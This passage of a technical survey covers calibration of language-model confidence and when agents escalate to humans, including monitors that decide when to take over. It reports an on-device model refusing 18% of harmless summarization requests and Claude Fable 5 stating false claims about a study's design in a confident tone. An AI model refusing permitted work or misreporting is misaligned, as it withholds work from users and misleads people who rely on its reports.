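Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using questions whose answers they know. The probe then needs no further labels.

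*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several of these signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. First-token entropy reached 0.70. Linear probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on the layer and token, and the study's main probe scored 0.81. The model's activations therefore contained much more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence did.

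Cacioli also lists an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. This score isn't comparable with the others because the measure counts how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A user without the key can see only whether the samples agree.

### What training did to calibration

Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, language models are often well calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training has tended to damage this calibration. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes a model towards a single highly rated response. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points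 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Some newer methods reward the stated confidence as well. One of them, RLCR, uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, stating 95% earns −0.52 on average. Stating 20% earns 0.04, the most it can get for that answer.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found an obstacle to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces, and the three open models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model produces it. A model that almost never states 20% therefore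 learns very slowly that stating 20% is sometimes rewarded.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and relabel the confidence in each response as

c* = ½ × (share of the 50 that were right) + ½ × z

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a confidence of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average confidence equals the true success rate of 60%. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones so that it doesn't copy mistakes. It is then trained with reinforcement learning.

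Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems. The table shows average results on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight others, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
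| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The improvement is large and partly carries over to new kinds of task, although the calibration error there is still twice as high. With CalibSFT alone, ECE on the new tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but had become worse at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

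Cacioli had a similar problem when training Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten samples were right. The first attempt used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. The stated number became even less informative. An exploratory second attempt included the other questions and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.77 on trivia, but only from 0.54 to 0.62 on a different benchmark. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. On trivia, it was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%.

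### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Many apps use small language models that run on the user's device, often with no other system checking their output. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. On trivia and general-knowledge questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but only about three in ten answers were right. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

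The researchers then tested whether a user could spot the errors in some other way. They took 3,019 of the model's high-confidence answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right from 15 features visible to a user, including length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57.

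Pandey and colleagues describe this result as statistically equivalent to chance, but their test counts anything clearly below 0.60 as equivalent. The 95% interval for the first classifier runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so there is a signal, but it is too weak to be useful. They also state that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than those of three comparable models, but one of the three, Gemma 3 4B, scored slightly lower, at 0.54. The other two scored 0.59 and 0.64. The 15 features include no knowledge of the subject, so a well-informed reader might do better, but the study didn't test real users.

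The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, compared with 7–26% for the other models. Yet it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarize a text, while the others refused none. A single caution setting would be unlikely to fix both problems, because making the model more cautious would probably increase the refusals.

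The table shows how well several signals separated the Apple model's right answers from its wrong ones. The hedging measure compares how often the model expresses doubt in its reasoning with how often it checks its own work.

| Signal | Responses needed | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
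| Length of the response | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Response length was a useful confidence signal on the maths problems, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard, but it was uninformative on trivia questions. Only repeated sampling worked reasonably well on both.

An app developer can check a model's confidence without access to its internals by generating five answers and withholding the result when they disagree too much. In a test on 103 trivia questions, the model alone got 44 right, or 43%. With the agreement check, it answered only 29 questions and got 24 of those right, or 83%. The check withheld 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 right ones. On 76 questions with false premises, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3%.

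This is a real gain for a method that requires no retraining. But the method requires five times as much generation, which uses battery power and can slow the app. The 83% is a rough figure because, with only 29 answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 92%. The model still stated nearly 100% confidence in the answers that passed, so a user who believed that stated confidence would be overconfident.

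### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Repeated samples, like the members of an ensemble, can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time. Five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, and in those cases the semantic entropy will be zero. If the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, five samples will all agree on it 95% of the time. Taking 20 samples reduces these figures to 12% and 82%. Extra samples therefore help detect a mistake that the model makes somewhat inconsistently, but they help little in detecting one it makes almost every time.

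Consistent failure seems to be common in small models. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, all ten were right for 963 questions and all ten were wrong for 729. Only 308 questions had a mixture. The wrong answers to a question may have differed from one another, in which case semantic entropy would have detected the variation.

The problem can be worse when a system looks up documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If each sample uses the same documents, an error in the search affects all of them. For a question q and an answer r, the probability of the answer is

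p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) × p(c | q)

where c is the set of documents that the search returns. If the search nearly always returns the same set, repeated sampling only tests how the model varies when it reads that set. It never tests what the model would answer if the search had found something else.

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, gives the example of a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search settles on Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby. All five sampled answers are "Ramesses II".

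Julka measured how often repeated samples agree on a wrong answer in two retrieval systems. One finds passages of text that resemble the question, and the other also follows links in a graph of people, places and things. With five samples per question, all five agreed for 59% of the first system's wrong answers and 42% of the second's. No threshold on semantic entropy could catch these errors without rejecting every answer, because samples that all agree have zero entropy, the best possible score.

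These percentages are upper limits on how often a repeated search error was to blame, because not all of the errors came from the search. The model may have been wrong despite having good documents, or the benchmark's own answer may have been ambiguous. But the cause doesn't affect whether an overseer who relies on agreement is warned of an error.

Other parts of the system can reveal some errors. In the temple example, the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, so checking the answer against them raised a warning. Across the study, scores for agreement and for support from the passages were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so each can catch errors the other misses. Julka also tried accepting an answer only if it passed three checks: agreement among samples, support from the passages, and support from the search itself. This raised accuracy from 70% to 92%, but only 8% of answers qualified.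 Accepted answers were 82% accurate outside the clinical questions used to set up the rule. If the documents contain the mistake, the passages will support the wrong answer and the samples will agree on it.

### What the activations hold

Researchers have also looked inside models for information about accuracy that doesn't appear in their output. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy.

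Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence that the same model stated when it only had to rate its chances. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly at right angles, so this result shows only that the two probes are no more alike than expected by chance. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions, which were about as far apart as random ones.

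The wording of the request also mattered. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same response, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. It may therefore be better to ask for the confidence in a separate request, at least for models like these.

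Miao and Ungar corrected the stated confidence by using the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on a question. They then added a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations to move the stated confidence towards that estimate. On a mathematics benchmark, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each corrected confidence is an average of 50 generated ratings, which takes a lot of compute. An overseer with access to the activations could read the probe's estimate instead.

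The results are good evidence that stated confidence leaves out information the model has, but much weaker evidence that a probe would work on unfamiliar questions. Miao and Ungar found that a confidence direction derived from mathematics problems also raised and lowered stated confidence on trivia and general-knowledge questions. This shows that the same direction controls stated confidence in each subject, not that a probe trained to predict accuracy in one subject can predict it in another. The accuracy probes in this study and in Cacioli's were tested on new questions from the datasets they were trained on.

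A probe may lose some accuracy on questions unlike those it was trained on. If it was trained on trivia, it might learn to recognize obscure names, because the model usually gets questions about them wrong. That wouldn't help an overseer judge the model's answers to algebra problems. In Cacioli's second attempt, the trained verbal confidence lost more than half of its advantage over chance on a different benchmark, and a probe could degrade in the same way.

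### Frontier models in 2026

Tests of larger and newer models give mixed results, sometimes for the same model. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Most of the 14 models they tested in June were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. Of the five models released in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. Both also stated confidence about 9 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

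*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the same two models, along with flagship models from four other companies, as agents. Each agent attempted 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented financial documents. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the relevant documents. In the "buried" condition, it also held many others. The models stated their confidence in a finished answer rather than forecasting whether they would complete a long task.

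| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 93% |
| Portraits | Claude Fable 5 | 83% | 89% |
| Documents, clean | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Documents, clean | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Documents, buried | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 79% |
| Documents, buried | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 81% |

(The last row covers the 118 answers for which Fable 5 gave a number.)

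GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more in 241 of its 246 answers about the documents. In those 241 answers, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 82% of the time. A developer who had checked its calibration only on portraits would not have been warned of this overconfidence. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition. When the evidence was buried, its confidence fell by about 4 points and its accuracy by about 9.

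The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. There were only 41 questions, and three attempts at the same question aren't independent evidence. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A more lenient grader changed 46 results from wrong to right across all six models and both conditions, or about 3% of the total. That would narrow GPT-5.6 Sol's gap but probably not close it. Regrading changes other figures more. In the buried condition, the six models stated a confidence of at least 80 in 72% of their wrong answers under the original grading, but in about 50% after a provisional regrading.

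Sánchez also looked at whether models from different companies fail on different questions, which matters when using a second model as a check. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after regrading, so the models tended to fail on the same questions, as ensemble members often do.

Sánchez recommends relying on "receipts" rather than confidence. A receipt links a claim to a particular place in a file, where someone else can check it. An incident during the writing of the paper shows why each claim needs its own link. Fable 5, which was helping with the work, produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the study's design in much the same tone.

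ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

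Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mainly because it was overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models often stated 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that, which is a safer error than overconfidence.

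Outside researchers produced all of these figures. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4, whose own report included calibration curves. They list reports from ten developers and found that none includes calibration metrics, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. Some of the reports do measure factual accuracy.

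The list ends at GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. It leaves out GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It also leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the survey can't show whether developers have resumed publishing calibration results for their newest models.

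## Agents that predict their own success and decide when to ask

An agent that fixes software or books flights has to use its confidence to decide whether to go ahead, stop or ask a person. The simplest rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below a set threshold.

### The price of asking

Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, sets the threshold by comparing costs. Suppose a wrong action costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and asking a person costs c. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting costs 1 − p on average, so asking is cheaper when

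p < 1 − c

If the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 1 for an error, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the asking penalty to the error penalty. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does as well when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the agent reports 95% confidence in every decision but is right only 70% of the time. It never asks, because 95% is above the threshold. Its errors cost 0.3 per decision on average, while asking would have cost 0.1, so its overconfidence costs 0.2 per decision. Underconfidence also wastes money. An agent that is right 98% of the time but reports 85% always asks, paying 0.1 per decision when acting would have cost 0.02 on average. But needless asking can waste at most 0.1 per decision here, while failing to ask can waste up to 0.9.

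The rule doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it only matters which side of the threshold the probability falls on. If the threshold is 90%, an agent that reports 99% when the true figure is 92% is miscalibrated, but it makes the same decision as a calibrated one.

Chow's rule treats asking as having a fixed cost, but people make mistakes too, and more on some cases than on others. Learning to defer takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best policy hands over a case when the model's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. If asking also costs c, and the human is right with probability h, the agent should ask when

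p < h − c

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, so acting alone has an expected loss of 0.3, and asking a human adds a fixed penalty of 0.1. The agent should ask a human who is right 95% of the time, because the expected loss falls to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. It shouldn't ask one who is right 75% of the time, because the expected loss rises to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. A blurry scan may be as hard for the doctor as for the classifier, so low confidence alone is a weak reason to hand it over. For the same reason, the case for deferring in the off-switch game is weaker with a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

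Mozannar and Sontag also explain why developers may want to train the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose a simple model can learn only one of two patient groups well. Trained alone, it fits a compromise between the two and does badly on both. If the doctor already handles one group perfectly, joint training lets the model specialize in the other. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to also choose what information the expert receives.

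### The thresholds that models use

Language models seem to have thresholds for escalating decisions to a human, even when nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict decisions from real records, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each prompt stated how accurate such predictions usually are. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

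That level was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, meaning the fitted line stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that swapped one model for another could get far more or far fewer questions with the same instructions.

The researchers then told the models that an error is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. This raised the share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B, and to 79% when the model also reasoned at length first. For GPT-5-mini, the share rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning.

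Fine-tuning worked best. After training on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and computing the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. Without the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Teaching a model to apply the rule is easy, but it still needs a sound probability to make good decisions.

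### Forecasting a whole task

For an agent, the relevant probability is usually that the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software tasks, each requiring changes to several files. One agent attempted the task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at different times:

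- Before the attempt, it could read the task and the code but not run anything.
- During the attempt, it saw the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the attempt, it reviewed the finished change. In one version it simply judged whether the change was correct, and in another it had to look for bugs first.

The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points, and how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures.

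| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Excess before | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Excess at 75% of the steps | 12 | 45 | −10 |
| Excess after, ordinary review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Excess after, looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

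The 55-point gap in the ordinary review comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. Its forecasts before the attempts averaged 99%, so under the costs in the earlier example, it would have started almost every task without asking.

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the ranking for any of the three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

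The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but the drop was not a useful warning of failure. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds at similar rates.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the change did fail. But for GPT, the bug search lowered forecasts about equally for successes and failures. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts using known outcomes would have given better calibration. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more for failures than for successes, though the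 difference was not statistically significant.

All three models now have successors. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found smaller gaps for GLM-5.2, a strong open model, on command-line tasks. Its forecasts before starting were 13 points too high on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while those of two small models were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

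### A hundred open conjectures

Forecasts can be far too high and still help people choose what to work on. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each, then attempted them over about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that were already solved and five with faulty statements, leaving 87.

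The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, all with computer-checked proofs.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

As probabilities, the forecasts were worse than stating 50% for every problem, with a Brier score of 0.351 rather than 0.25. Their ECE was 0.513. But their AUROC was 0.714, so they still ranked the problems fairly well. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%), so the forecasts would have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 attempts decide where to start.

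AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so dividing every forecast by six would leave it at 0.714 while lowering the average forecast to 10.3% and the ECE to about 0.06. But the divisor comes from these same results, and another branch of mathematics could need a different one.

The study's findings are limited because the model chose its own problems. The model made no forecasts below 50%, so the study doesn't show whether it can recognize a hopeless problem. Choosing problems by their forecasts also favours those whose chances the model has overestimated, as in the optimizer's curse. The forecasts were still miscalibrated, since a calibrated model would have succeeded on 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, however many others it had passed over. But the average gap of 51 points may be much larger than it would be on problems somebody else had picked. The model's ranking of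 problems might also look better across a wider range that included some obviously out of reach.

The AUROC is also based on only nine successes, so by a standard approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the problems as independent, and five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems.

### Combining confidence over many steps

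*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, explains why multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong estimate of its overall chance of success, even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. For a task with twenty steps at 95% each, this method gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a hidden coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated, and the product is 25%. The task actually succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step needed tails instead, the product would still be 25%, but the task would never succeed. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

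P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The chance that every step of a task succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. An agent usually can't observe these chances directly, because an early mistake may still be hidden. Many agents can also retry a failed step, so one failure doesn't necessarily mean the task fails.

The simple product of an agent's step confidences is too low when errors tend to occur together and too high when the agent is overconfident. If the agent reports 98% for steps that succeed 95% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 67% instead of 36%. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as correlation. On longer tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, correlation mattered more. The product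 of the actual step success rates implied a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the true figure was 62%.

The agents also had to forecast at every step whether the whole task would succeed. The household tasks allowed up to 50 steps, and the question-answering tasks up to six. The gaps below are forecast minus actual success, in percentage points. The step-count column shows how well a simple model that used only the number of steps taken could rank the runs.

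| Task and model | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 | Above 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Every model was overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Successful household runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 45 is probably failing, but the forecasts didn't reflect this. A single calibration score for the whole run can hide the problem, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence.

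On the household tasks, step count ranked runs better than the forecasts did. Llama's forecasts of success were higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Recalibrating them reduced the calibration error to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same low probability, and the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. On the question-answering tasks, the forecasts ranked runs better than step count did, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable for Qwen.

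Agents can also correct an error too late to complete the task. In household runs with at least one error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models reported about 85% confidence in the action at that step. The agents undid the damage in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one run in ten succeeded, because the agent had too few steps left.

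Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent at every step for reporting a confidence that had a low Brier score against the attempt's final outcome. On household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent's success rate did not drop. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, so its confidence is more useful for assigning tasks than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

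### Whether an intervention would help

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats handing over during a task as a problem of when to stop, and derives a limit on the extra loss that depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate is. Calibration matters when a fixed rule turns the estimate into a decision. In the first example, correcting the estimate from 95% to 70% would make the agent ask and reduce its loss by 0.2 per decision. But a probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues. Two agents may both have an 80% chance of failing, one because it has opened the wrong file and the other because it has already emailed the wrong person, but a human can easily rescue only the first task.

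Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this difference by branching. Ordinary records show only what followed the action that somebody took, so the researchers replayed each run to a chosen point and tried every option from there. On household tasks, the options were to continue, hand over to an expert or quit. The value of intervening is

value = expected result after intervening − expected result after continuing

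where the result includes the costs. They then trained monitors that saw only the run so far and had to choose an option. The measure was regret, the average shortfall from the best branch.

A monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51, while one trained to predict the result of handing over had a regret of 0.09 with the same inputs, type of model and decision rule. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best at 46% and quitting was best at 48%, and these two groups of points were mixed together all along the scale.

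Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 when the best thresholds were chosen separately for the original and recalibrated scores. If recalibration preserves the order of the scores, any decision it allows was already available with a different threshold on the original scores.

An overseer can use a well-calibrated failure signal to estimate how many runs will fail, but not to decide which ones to spend time on. Suppose 100 runs each have an 80% chance of failing, and the overseer has time to take over 50. A takeover would raise the chance of success from 20% to 90% in half of the runs and change nothing in the rest. The signal is perfectly calibrated but gives every run the same score, so it doesn't help the overseer choose. Taking over 50 runs at random would add 17.5 successes on average, compared with 35 if the overseer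 chose the 50 runs where a takeover helps.

The advantage held up in a test on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from smaller models. Handing over when the predicted chance of failure was high led to handovers in 48% of tasks and success in 37%. The monitor trained on intervention results handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every task led to success in only 40%. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times. On the study's scale, where a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, the better monitor scored only 0.03 above quitting every task at the start.

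The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer, regret fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, because the intervention was too weak for its timing to matter much. At the other extreme, if help always works and always carries the same penalty, an overseer needs to know only the chance of failure, and Chow's rule applies.

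Branching also roughly doubled the cost of running tasks, though in one test, using a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the gain. It requires tasks that can be replayed, and a sent email or completed payment can't be. When replay is impossible, an overseer could instead take over a random share of the risky runs and compare them with similar runs left to continue. This takes many runs but shows where taking over helps.
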